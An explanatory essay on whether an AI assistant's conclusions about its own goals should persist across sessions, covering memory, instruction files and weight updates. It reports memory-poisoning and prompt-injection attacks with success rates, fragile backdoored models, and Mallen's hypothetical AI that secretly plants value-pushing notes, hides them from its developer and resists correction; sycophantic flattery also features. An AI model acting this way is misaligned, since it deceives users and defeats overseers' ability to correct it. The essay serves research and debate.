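# Whether an AI's reflection should be kept from durably changing its goals

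## How an AI's conclusion about its own goal is kept or lost

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chat assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT run on LLMs. Developers train these models toward goals such as answering helpfully and refusing dangerous requests, but the training does not always instil the intended goals. Current models can also reason about those goals in plain language and can conclude that one of them is mistaken. In the simplest way of running a model, that conclusion is lost when the conversation ends. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether it should stay that way, and understanding their disagreement requires knowing what a model retains and where.

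### Weights, context and sessions

A model's patterns are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Developers set most of them by training on text, then adjust them to shape behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes these adjustments. The company has the model write responses to prompts, rates the responses with a set of reward signals, and changes the weights to make higher-rated responses more likely. A trained goal is a tendency produced by these changes, not a line of code that someone wrote.

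*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing keeps the weights fixed while the model is in use, so users are meant to get the same model that evaluators tested.

The context window is the text available to a model as it writes a reply: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the messages so far, any documents or search results, and the reply in progress. Its size is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic puts the limit at up to a million tokens, depending on the model. Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* equates 128,000 tokens with a 300-page book.

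A session is one continuous conversation or task, during which the text the model processes keeps growing. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, describes an interface that retains nothing between requests, so the programmer's software sends the whole conversation again with each new message. The programmer can also write earlier replies that Claude never gave. (An optional feature, still in beta, stores the conversation on Anthropic's side, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request.) When an assistant seems to change its mind halfway through a conversation, the same weights are processing a longer transcript that now includes the argument for changing.

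Let *W* stand for the model's weights and *C* for the text in its context window. Each reply is a sample from a probability distribution, P(reply | *C*, *W*). Reasoning adds text to *C* but doesn't change *W*. Changing *W* takes a separate computation that calculates and stores new weights, and this computation doesn't ordinarily run when the model answers users. The next session begins with *W* and some starting text, *C*₀. Apart from chance and what the next user types, it will differ from the last session only if *W*, *C*₀ or the software around the model has changed in between.

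Frozen weights hold *W* constant. Stateless deployment is a stronger condition in which each session starts from the same state and leaves nothing for the next, so *C*₀ stays constant too. A product with frozen weights can still have persistent memory, meaning stored text or data that an AI writes in one session and reads in later ones. The Oxford Martin article's remark that with fixed weights every interaction starts fresh is therefore true of the weights but not of such a product. Knoche compares a model with this kind of memory to a patient who cannot form new memories but keeps a diary. The patient behaves differently on Tuesday because of what they wrote on Monday, though nothing inside them has changed. A service that keeps no notes can also behave differently next week, if its operator has been training new weights on users' reactions.

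The term "continual learning" has no settled meaning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses it only for changes to weights. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* uses it for any persistent update during deployment, whether to the weights, the context window, memory banks, the surrounding software or the tools. The present question is about lasting changes in behaviour, however they happen, so the broader definition suits it better.

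### An assistant that decides approval is the wrong target

A flawed goal is one that an AI acquires in training and that differs from what its developers intended, or that they would reject if they were better informed. For example, an assistant trained on users' ratings might come to pursue users' approval, when its developer wanted it to serve users' interests.

Something close to this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that the clicks had probably amplified the shift. People noticed the fault in GPT‑4o, but in the case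 imagined here the assistant notices it too.

A user shows an AI assistant a plan to put his savings into a restaurant, and it praises the plan. He writes back that he is relieved, because everyone else has told him not to do it. The assistant reasons that it gave praise because praise earns good ratings, that ratings were supposed to indicate whether it had helped, and that here praise earns a good rating without helping him. It concludes that approval is the wrong goal. In this debate, "reflection" means explicit reasoning like this about whether one's own goals are right, clear or consistent.

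An AI may start to question its own goals without special prompting. Seth Herd's *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) describes a hypothetical future agent, a capable one, sorting product reviews. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for a system with roughly human breadth of ability.) The agent finishes a subtask, asks what the subtask was for, traces it to the user's request, and then asks why it follows users' requests. Herd thinks it is unsafe to assume that agents will always stop before that last question. As of September 2025, he reported finding no experiments that directly tested the effects of reasoning about goals.

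Three separate things could happen after the restaurant conversation. The assistant could judge its goal mistaken. It could act differently for the rest of the session, perhaps by telling the man that his rent estimate is far too low. It could also act differently in later sessions, so that the next person with a bad plan hears about its problems too.

An AI that judges its goal mistaken may not change its behaviour, and any change may not last beyond the session. An assistant can write that approval is the wrong target and still end on a compliment, because the weights that produce compliments have not changed. If it does become frank, the transcript keeps it frank, but only for that conversation. Later sessions will change only if something carries the conclusion into them. A durable goal change is a change in what an AI pursues that outlasts the session in which it arose. The gap is the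 separation between an AI judging its goal mistaken and that judgement changing how it behaves in later sessions.

The dispute is mainly about shifts that last beyond a single session. A shift within one chat affects one user and ends when the chat does. The distinction is less clear for an agent that works on a single task for days, because its session is very long. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* counts learning within a very long context as a weak form of continual learning.

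### Five things that can happen to the conclusion

| Where the conclusion goes | Who can see the change | How far it spreads | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere: the session ends | The user, and the operator if it keeps transcripts | Not beyond that conversation | Nothing to undo |
| One user's memory | The operator, and the user if the product displays its saved notes | That user's later sessions | Delete the note |
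| An instruction file that many instances load | Anyone with access to the file | Every instance that loads it | Restore the old file and hunt for copies |
| A weight update | Developers, through training data and tests | Everyone who uses the new version | Return to earlier weights |
| Developers, who retrain the successor | Developers, and the public if they publish | Everyone who uses the successor | Bring back the old model, or retrain again |

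When the session simply ends, the conclusion has no further effect on the model. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) notes that until recently this was true of all reflection in a chat. If the transcript is stored, a user can reopen it and put the argument back into the context window, but a new conversation starts without it. The conclusion can still recur, because another would-be restaurateur can lead the assistant to the same view tomorrow from the same weights and starting text. A thousand sessions might reach it separately without any of them building on another.

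Memory features change this by adding to *C*₀. They typically summarise past conversations into a profile and insert it at the start of each new one. Suppose the assistant saves the line "Approval is the wrong target; point out weaknesses in plans." The user's next session then starts with that line in the context. People can read and check such a note, but they cannot always tell from it whether the assistant's goal has changed. If the assistant had saved "This user prefers blunt criticism", it would behave in much the same way, and an assistant that still sought approval would have good reason to save that note. A note that looks like a plain statement of fact can also shift goals. Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) gives the example of an agent that stores the belief that "people" includes some animals or AIs, which greatly changes how its old commitment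 to being helpful and harmless to people applies. Memory does not necessarily help an assistant stop seeking approval. OpenAI reported cases in which user memory made flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

An instruction file works the same way but reaches more instances. Coding agents commonly load a text file, often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, whenever they start work on a project. If the approval-seeking assistant is one of these agents, it might add: "Do not write reports to please the reviewer. List failing tests first." Every instance that opens the project then reads the instruction, including instances that never went through the reasoning behind it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* treats several agents sharing one CLAUDE.md as an early case of direct spread between instances, and calls reflection "infectious" where instances share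 memories. It prefers text-based learning overall but concedes that an agent can copy a text file far more easily than anyone can copy a model's weights. Restoring the old file therefore may not remove the instruction everywhere, because other instances may have repeated it in their own notes.

When an AI's weights are updated, what enters them may not be the conclusion it reached. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a maker of programming software, turns users' reactions to its Composer model into rewards, updates the weights, runs tests and ships a new version as often as every five hours. This kind of process reinforces whatever draws a good reaction. In the restaurant conversation, it could well push against the assistant's new view, since people tend to be annoyed when they hear that their plan is bad. The conclusion would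 enter the weights more directly if a developer or an automatic process selected the assistant's own reasoning as training material. Lasting change can also occur without reflection. At one point, Composer increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward scheme did not penalise it for code it had not written. Cursor's staff noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

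Developers can inspect the data that went into an update and test the resulting model, but they cannot read the change in the weights as they would read a note. The Oxford Martin article adds that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. Developers are left with rollback, which restores an earlier saved state but also discards anything useful the model has learned since. OpenAI had a recent version to return to when it reversed its GPT‑4o update. The reversal took about 24 hours, with a system prompt change from the night before as a stopgap. If a new version appears every few hours, somebody must first work out when the problem began. A bounded update can also move a system only a limited distance from the version that evaluators tested, whereas a long series of unbounded updates can move it arbitrarily far.

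In the remaining case, developers read the restaurant transcript, agree with the assistant that approval is a bad target, and train the next model differently, leaving the current model unchanged. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out the values the company trains toward, says that a given model could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views and asks that humans be able to correct them. Anthropic also writes that if Claude comes to disagree with something in the document after reflection, "we want to know about it."

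One limited formal channel is the interview Anthropic holds with each model before retiring it. Under its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company records the model's preferences about future models but does not promise to act on them. A pilot interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6 produced requests for a standard interview process and better support for users attached to particular models, and Anthropic responded to both. Both changes were procedural and did not alter a successor's goals. Anthropic also commits to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, so the old version remains available if a retrained one proves worse.

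### Where the gap came from

The reasons given in this literature for freezing weights are practical, and nobody seems to have built the gap to stop models from acting on their own conclusions. Neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn new things. Learning during use takes extra computation, and Knoche points out that giving each user separate weights would lose the savings from serving many people with a single copy. Cursor says its own rapid updates are unusual because most providers train on fixed datasets or the work of paid labellers and release a new model every few months.

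Safety work then developed around the frozen model. Developers deliberately use the pause before release to run tests, and the results are informative about later behaviour largely because the weights don't change. According to the abstract of the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), many existing evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static base model. So the gap became useful for safety although it wasn't designed for that, and developers have already narrowed it by adding memory features for commercial reasons.

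That history does not settle whether to keep the gap now that engineers can close it. One position is to keep it, so that an AI cannot change its own later behaviour based on its judgement about its goals. The opposing position is to close it, so that a system that correctly spots a flawed goal can stop pursuing it. A compromise would add a review gate, where a proposed lasting change takes effect only if a human reviewer approves it. All three positions let developers read the restaurant transcript and train a better successor. They differ on whether the assistant may write the note, the file or the update itself, and whether anyone must approve it first.

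## The case for keeping the gap

Most of the researchers whose work supports keeping the gap had other aims. Some study attacks on AI memory, others warn that safety tests will stop working once models learn in use, and most would rather make lasting memory safer than do without it. Their work still gives reasons to let an AI's conclusions about its goals expire with the session, at least until someone can make lasting change safe. Ending them there limits the damage from an attack, keeps test results valid, stops rare values from spreading between instances, and prevents an AI from making its own mistakes permanent.

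### Containing a successful attack

Suppose a user persuades a stateless assistant that its commitment to honesty is a prejudice. He can get dishonest help for the rest of that conversation, but he must win the argument again in the next one, and nobody else's assistant has changed. If the assistant could save its new view, he would only have to win once, and anyone whose assistant loaded the same memory would get the altered version too.

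An attacker doesn't even need to talk to the assistant. In prompt injection, someone puts instructions into an email, document or web page that an AI will read, hoping that it will follow them. Memory poisoning uses the same method to corrupt what the AI stores. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email falsely stating that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that saves the statement as a preference might leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context window.

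Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured how often such attacks work on six current models. The attacker could alter a document that the assistant would read, but could not see or edit the assistant's memory. The attack succeeded only if the assistant stored a false memory about the user, retrieved it in a later conversation and acted on it. When the model itself chose what to save, GPT‑5.5 stored false memories about preferences or behaviour in 99.8% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. For memories meant to change what an agent does with its tools, the rates were 91.5% for GPT‑5.5 and 6.5% for Sonnet. When the later request was on a related topic, the attack completed all three stages and changed conversational behaviour in 41% to 74% of cases, depending on the model, and agents' actions in 3% to 66%. On unrelated requests, it succeeded at most 5% of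 the time.

Getting an agent to store planted content seems easier than getting it to act on that content. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, reported that agents saved planted content 98% of the time on average and later acted on it about 60% of the time. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested ten agents without defences and found corruption rates between 55% and 67%. Content that arrived through tools or other agents did more harm than content from users, so a developer who guards only against manipulative users would miss the more harmful source. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, compared two agents and concluded that the more freely an agent writes and retrieves memories, the easier it is to poison. This is a problem because free use of memory also makes an agent good at long tasks.

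This research is young. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. The newer experiments mostly plant facts and instructions, which is somewhat different from arguing a model out of a value. They do show that text chosen by an outsider can enter memory and steer later sessions, the step that the containment argument depends on most.

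Some companies already try to plant lasting instructions in AI assistants' memory. Microsoft's *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages that carry hidden instructions to remember a company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count covers attempts, so it doesn't show how many assistants stored the instructions, but a company would have little reason to write "remember" into a prompt if assistants forgot everything at the end of the session.

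A critic can reply that these are faults in how assistants decide what to save, and that engineers should fix those decisions and keep the memory. Some evidence supports this. With carefully optimised defensive instructions, Pulipaka and colleagues cut GPT‑5.4's storage of false behavioural memories from 99.4% to zero. Ordinary use also helps. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the planted instruction affected at most 5.3% of later tasks in any of the five memory systems they tested, and none in one system.

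Attackers adapt to defences. After Pulipaka and colleagues redesigned their attack to get around the defence, its success rate against Kimi‑K2.6 rose from 6.2% to 64.6%, though GPT‑5.4 stayed below 3%. Low rates also add up over many sessions. The runs in Yang and colleagues' test averaged about 22 tasks, so a 5.3% hijacking rate means roughly one hijacked task per run, and in the worst-affected system 45% of runs contained at least one. Ending the session protects later ones even if nobody recognises the attack. It also protects them when a sincere user with a bad argument convinces the assistant of something false, which no attack filter is designed to catch.

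### Keeping test results valid

Safety work is now the last thing to shape a model, because developers usually freeze the weights before they test and release it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage of safety interventions. If a system keeps learning after release, its working environment shapes it last. A developer can remove training tasks that reward bad habits, but nobody chooses a customer's tasks for their effect on the model's character. The post compares such a system to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. An agent that learns on the job could also pick up dangerous knowledge that its developer had kept out of the training text.

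The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its safety tests and then updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Answering security researchers' legitimate questions about software vulnerabilities makes it better at exploiting them. Users who object to its refusals usually turn out to be legitimate, so it learns to give way when someone objects. It might also learn to behave more cautiously when questions have the formal, systematic style of a test. After six months, the original test results no longer describe the model, even though nobody has attacked it. The Initiative says the evaluation has a "half-life".

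A system that learns from everything also learns from its tests, so testing it more often may teach it to pass them without making it safer. Stephanie Chan raises the same worry in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* Developers publish a model card with each major release, reporting what they tested and what they found. These tests examine one static model, and Chan considers both the tests and the reinforcement learning that gives a model its desired behaviour too expensive to run continually. She says how much this matters depends on how many models there are, how often they update and how much each update changes them. In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute. Inexpensive classifiers that run during use might still work, but she doubts that they would be enough.

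These arguments make drift plausible. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove something about what tests can establish at all. Let *O* be a set of forbidden pairs (*x*, *y*), such as a request for a bomb recipe paired with a working recipe. A model *f* with weights *θ* passes the test if *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* for every pair in *O*. A single training step on some data *V* then changes the weights:

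θ⁺ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

Here L measures the model's error on *V*, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and α is the step size. The model is robust if it still passes after this step for every α ≥ 0. Bakman and colleagues prove, under mild technical conditions, that passing before the update does not imply passing after it, whatever *O* and *V* are. They also prove that no test based only on a model's outputs can certify that the model is robust, even with unlimited questions.

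Two models can give identical answers and still respond differently to the same training. Suppose a model computes *f*(*x*) = *w*₂*w*₁*x*, with both weights equal to 1 in one version, and *w*₁ = 100 and *w*₂ = 0.01 in another. Both versions return *x* for every input, so questioning cannot tell them apart. But a small training step shifts the output by an amount proportional to *w*₁² + *w*₂², which is 2 for the first version and about 10,000 for the second, so the same step moves the second version's output about 5,000 times as far. Large networks have far more ways to vary their weights without changing their answers. Their weights can be arranged so that a harmless update produces a particular forbidden answer, and the number of such answers that can be hidden in a network grows with its spare parameters.

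Bakman and colleagues then deliberately built fragile language models, training them to behave well before an update and badly after it. The update was one step on 32 harmless examples. The table shows the share of safe responses to 500 harmful requests for a small Llama model.

| Model | Before the update | After a step on general instructions | After a step on maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
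| Ordinary | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| Deliberately fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 92.3% |

The top row also gives the best objection to relying on this result, because the ordinary model barely changed. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that such extreme fragility is common in normal training. Their theorem also concerns changes to weights, so it does not directly apply to an assistant that keeps its weights frozen and writes itself notes. A developer could cap the length of the notes, read them, and rerun the tests with the notes loaded. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* is cautiously optimistic that behavioural tests will remain good enough for this bounded, text-based learning. Tests of a frozen model do not cover every document it will process in use either.

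Defenders of the gap can accept all of this and still say that once a model changes, its earlier passing test results need further support, such as knowledge of how the update works or a fresh round of tests. Milder failures do happen without sabotage, as in the earlier studies cited by Bakman and colleagues, where further training on harmless data weakened models' refusals. So the argument is strong against frequent, unreviewed weight updates and much weaker against a page of readable notes. It also has little to do with reflection in particular. A coding assistant's test report becomes outdated just as surely when its weights change to learn a company's house style as when it revises its goals, so anyone who relies on this argument has to explain why ordinary learning should be allowed.

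### Selection among instances

A developer may run many copies of one model at once, and their behaviour varies with what each is reading. In *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, published in May 2025, Alex Mallen argued that shared long-term memory would favour some of those variations over others. "Memetic" refers to ideas that spread by copying, much as genes do. The post appeared on the blog of Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their developers.

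The argument starts with a model that behaves well almost everywhere. In a few unusual contexts, an instance forms an aim that extends beyond its current task and wants influence over what happens later. Without memory, this aim ends with the session, but shared memory lets the instance leave notes for later instances. An instance that cares only about finishing its task has no particular reason to write about values, while one with a long-term aim does, because future instances that share the aim will help achieve it. Notes that push values will therefore come disproportionately from instances with such aims. Some later instances adopt the aim from these notes and write more of them, so a rare disposition becomes common. Mallen adds that many long-term, influence-seeking values are dangerous.

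Mallen's example is an AI that, in some contexts, dislikes how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. Usually it does something trivial, such as replacing meaningless filler text with filler it finds more pleasant. Occasionally it writes a prominent note in a memory bank that people cannot read, urging later instances to care more about AI welfare. It keeps this secret because it expects the developer to object to the cost. Over time the concern could grow strong enough to motivate the AI to secretly corrupt the data used to train future models. Mallen says the AI's motives here might be justifiable, but the danger is that AIs with a value nobody approved would gain power over the developer.

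A value could spread between instances of an AI much as a disease spreads between people. Let *R* be the average number of later instances that take up a value from each instance that holds it. The value dies out if *R* is below 1, but if *R* is 2, a value that starts in one instance in 10,000 could reach most of them after about 13 rounds of copying. Mallen gives a reason why influence-seeking values should have a higher *R* than others, but doesn't estimate whether it would exceed 1. The spread also depends on the AI controlling the channel that passes values to later instances. Mallen points out that training on human feedback doesn't obviously provide such a channel, since people decide which behaviour to reinforce.

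Audits before release could easily miss the problem. At that stage the model may never scheme (secretly work against its developers while appearing to cooperate), or it may do so too rarely for testers to notice. Testers could give it an artificial memory bank as large as a real one, but they could not easily reproduce the way a real one develops, as thousands of instances decide what to keep and what to pass on. A full deployment also involves far more activity than any testing budget covers.

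Mallen called the risk "currently speculative". He knew of no clear example and could not say whether such values would spread through stored text, shared files or continual training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* has since pointed to a related but weaker case, Adele Lopez's account of chatbot personas that persuade users to post "seed prompts", which other people then use to call up the same persona. This is some evidence that self-spreading patterns can arise in language models, but users did the copying, and it remains unclear how well such a pattern would do in a working memory system. Experiments on drift, covered in a later section, are more directly relevant.

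The weak point in the argument is the step from wanting to spread a value to succeeding. An instance may want its successors to share an aim, but most of them start out well behaved and could ignore its note, delete it or report it to a person. An honest instance also has a reason to want honest successors, so selection need not favour bad values. Mallen's answer to the first point is that an AI spreading a value on purpose will try to get round whatever would stop it. Crude notes get caught, so the ones that survive are more likely to be subtle or to look like helpful advice. On the second point, bad values have far more room to spread because they start in almost no instances, while training has already put good values in nearly all of them.

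Keeping the gap blocks the process at its first step, at least where the gap is complete. It doesn't stop an instance from leaving instructions in a shared codebase or a company's chat channel, which Mallen counts as possible forms of long-term memory. In proposing his countermeasures, which belong to the case for human review, he accepts that some memory will exist.

### Entrenched mistakes

The last argument is that an AI might reflect in good faith, reach a wrong conclusion and save it, even without an attacker or competition among instances. The mistake would then affect how the AI judges everything else, including attempts to correct it.

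Suppose the assistant from the restaurant conversation rightly rejects approval as a goal, but then goes too far and saves the line "What users say they want is not a reliable guide to what helps them." In the next session, it reads this line as a settled finding, without the conversation that prompted it. When a user asks it to be gentler, it interprets the request as more of the approval-seeking it resolved to resist. When its developer tells it to respect users' wishes, it suspects the developer of caring about ratings. It takes each attempt to correct it as further evidence for the saved line. In a stateless deployment, the mistake would have affected only one conversation.

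Reflection may be especially prone to this because it tends to produce general rules. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* uses Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for the process in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. One example is a person moving from everyday morality to utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total welfare. The result may be an improvement, such as concern for animals, but an extreme form of utilitarianism that counts only suffering could seem to justify mass killing. A mistaken principle affects every decision that falls under it, whereas a mistaken judgement about one restaurant plan affects only that plan. This argument requires only that reflection sometimes leads to bad principles, and a later section considers whether it leads to good ones more often.

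Work on memory poisoning offers some indirect evidence that stored errors reinforce themselves. An agent that acts on a planted instruction may record what it did, which creates a second memory that supports the same action. In Letta, one of the systems Yang and colleagues tested, 21% of later sessions that retrieved a planted instruction retrieved both the original and a copy. When they used a planted text optimised for that system, the figure rose to 53%, and the share of retrievals that led the agent to carry out the instruction rose from 24% to 64%. They suggest that several matching memories can make an instruction look like an established requirement. The optimised wording may simply have been more persuasive, so the numbers do not isolate the effect of repetition. Nobody in this experiment tried to correct the agents, so it offers little evidence on whether an AI would resist people's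 attempts to correct its stored mistakes.

Opponents can point out that frozen weights also preserve errors. If training has made an assistant seek approval, it will do so in every session until someone retrains it, even if it clearly recognizes the problem. Opponents can also argue that a bad memory is easier to remove than a trained habit, and Mallen himself notes that developers can almost always return an AI to its initial state.

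But a reset helps only if somebody notices that one is needed, and developers will often rely on AI systems to read the growing store of memories. Mallen warns that an AI that endorses a value it finds there may choose not to report it. A flaw in frozen weights stays the same while people study it. Developers can run the same test repeatedly, and in a stateless deployment the model retains nothing from earlier attempts to correct it. This makes the flaw easier to investigate, but users still encounter it every day in the meantime.

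## The case that the gap blocks correction of flawed goals

When a session ends, an assistant loses the conclusions it reached, whether sound or foolish. Its users lose little by this if training gave it the right goals. But if training went wrong, keeping the assistant exactly as its developer released it also keeps its mistakes, and anyone weighing the dangers of lasting change should take this into account.

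### Corrections that have to be made again

Suppose the approval-seeking assistant from the restaurant conversation has a million conversations a day, and in one in a thousand it works out that approval is the wrong target and becomes franker. Each day, 1,000 people get honest criticism from that point in the conversation on, and the other 999,000 get flattery. A year later the numbers are the same. If the first sound diagnosis could reach every later session, the flaw would last for about a thousand conversations, or roughly a minute and a half.

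The same arithmetic applies to bad conclusions. Let *p* be the chance that a session produces a sound correction and *B* the benefit of spreading it to all later sessions. Let *q* be the chance of a harmful revision and *H* the harm of spreading that. Letting conclusions persist helps on average only if *pB* > *qH*, though this is a crude test because a later session might repair a bad revision or undo a good one. The worse the original goal, the more there is to gain from changing it and the less there is to spoil. For an assistant whose goals are nearly right, most possible changes are for the worse. A later section considers whether reflection produces more good revisions than bad ones.

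One participant in an online discussion of Claude contrasted it with a person who regrets an action. The person can think about what went wrong, settle the conflict between temptation and principle, and behave differently from then on. Claude can write out similar reasoning, but whatever it settles is lost when the context window ends. The participant doubted that memory files would make up for this, because a person's note about what mattered yesterday does very little unless the rest of them is willing to follow it.

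Another participant replied that a little fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on selected notes or written reasoning would put Claude in much the same position as a person, and that a reasonably well-aligned model might even improve itself this way. But the participant cautioned that a model that can tell when it is in training might reflect well there without applying the lesson in ordinary use. Learning from reflection during real use would probably carry over better, but someone would have to keep checking how it was changing the model's goals. The participant admitted that such checking amounts to policing the model's thoughts, which might make the model distrustful, and had not worked out whether the idea was useful.

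If only selected notes enter the weights, a person or an automatic process has to choose them. A selector that could reliably identify the sound notes would already have solved most of the problem that makes people want the gap.

### Judgements that do not bind

Another objection to the gap is philosophical and has less to do with how many users get bad advice. Concluding that a goal is wrong commits a person to acting differently. If their behavior is no different the next day, we may doubt that they meant it.

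*Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* (Rousse, 2026) sets out what such commitment would require of a machine, though it takes no position on the gap. In its example, someone who judges that a food truck is closed has committed to a claim about the world, and should withdraw it if the window reopens. To do likewise, an AI system would have to store its stance as a commitment that persists across interactions, notice when new evidence conflicts with it, and revise it because the evidence showed it to be wrong. It would also need a motive to get things right, beyond producing a satisfying reply. Rousse argues that current language models clearly fall short, and not only because they usually keep nothing between conversations. On Rousse's account, a model that admits a mistake is producing a suitable reply and withdraws nothing, because it never held a commitment.

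Decades ago, work on artificial agents reached a related view, that future action needs both persistence and the possibility of revision. As *Proactive AI* (2026) recounts, Michael Bratman and colleagues treated plans as partial commitments that spare an agent from deciding everything anew at every moment, and Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formalised when a change of belief allows an agent to drop a goal. Natangelo (2025) likewise includes goal persistence and autonomous self-correction among five requirements for a model to remain the same interlocutor over time. The gap prevents an assistant from combining the two, because it cannot revise its trained goal, which persists, and does not keep any goal it reaches by revision.

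Some accounts of commitment are less demanding. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, follows the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami in holding that a commitment is more than a disposition to behave in a certain way. A committed agent must be ready to criticise itself when it falls short and to try to do better, if necessary by cultivating a disposition it lacks. People can be committed to helping those in need while knowing that they do too little. By this standard, an assistant that flatters someone could still be committed to honesty. It can criticise itself before the session ends, but it cannot cultivate a disposition that lasts. However, Fleig-Goldstein's own test requires only that a system can keep performing as well as its resources allow, by changing its strategy when its internal limits change. That definition doesn't mention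 memory between sessions, so an assistant might pass the test within one conversation.

Whichever account is right, the gap between what assistants say and what they can do has practical effects. Suppose the assistant apologises to the would-be restaurateur and promises to be franker next time. If it has no memory, it has made what *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls an empty commitment, a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or running environment can carry out. The paper tested models on 293 requests for later action, such as sending a reminder about rent or remembering a shellfish allergy. Four small models with public weights, given no tools and no information about what would persist, failed in 45.9% of responses, either by making an empty promise or by claiming to have done something they had not done. They failed most often, in 82% of responses,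 when asked to remember something for next time. The automatic checker tended to overcount failures, but even on the most lenient reading of its disputes with human annotators, the overall rate was at least 31.5%. GPT‑6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of responses, although it also judged its own replies.

These results show that many assistants talk as though their resolutions will bind them, but not that memory would fix this. When Tang and colleagues told the small models that they would not remember past conversations and could not act between messages, the failure rate fell to 25%. When they gave the models a memory tool instead, the rate was 28.8%, and in 10.4% of those responses the model said it had saved something when it hadn't. Having assistants be honest about their lack of persistence may be an easier fix than giving them memory.

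If an AI's judgements about its goals were binding, they would bind it even when they were wrong. Rousse wants a system that sometimes stands its ground when a user challenges it without good reason, and observes that training often rewards the opposite. Such a system could also resist a developer trying to correct its goals. Between people, someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it, as *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) notes in reviewing the philosophy of promising. But an assistant that decides by itself that its goal is mistaken has made no promise to anyone, so it is unclear who could release it. Unless the developer can, the argument from commitment supports the entrenchment that defenders of the gap fear.

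### Values that stop changing

A goal can be flawed by a standard that nobody holds yet. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the hypothetical example of ancient Greeks building powerful AI systems with values that people today would find unethical. Writers call this danger value lock-in, which *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines as a state in which some set of ideas, values or beliefs has become dominant and persistent.

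Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, argue that language models could bring this about without anyone intending it. Models are already used as assistants, teachers and writers, and experiments show that talking to an opinionated model changes people's views. Models learn their values from human writing and from people's ratings of their answers, both of which carry the moral blind spots of the time. They then pass those blind spots back to very many users, reinforcing prevailing opinion. Moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, has worked against prevailing opinion. If models reinforce current views without the process that revises them, mistakes that people would otherwise outgrow could last. Training a model more faithfully on today's preferences doesn't help, because the mistakes are in the preferences.

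Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, put part of this argument into equations. Let *V* stand for a user's values, *M* for the assistant's stored picture of those values, and *E* for the values that would best suit current conditions. In the simplest version, with one user and one assistant:

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user toward its stored picture, *w* is how quickly the user learns from experience, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates the picture. If *E* moves at a steady speed *v*, the user eventually trails it by (α + λ)*v*/(λ*w*). With the simulations' default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, *w* = 0.05), the lag is 40 time steps' worth of change, compared with 20 for a user with no assistant. Slower updating lengthens the lag. If λ is zero, so that the picture never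 updates, the lag grows without limit. With α and *w* unchanged, the user's values would then move at only a third of the speed of *E*.

Sudden change can be worse. Tomašev and colleagues simulated a large shock to *E* in two populations. The population with weak assistant influence was badly out of step with *E* at first but recovered quickly. The population with strong influence stayed out of step, and its members kept using their assistants heavily because user and assistant still agreed with each other. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

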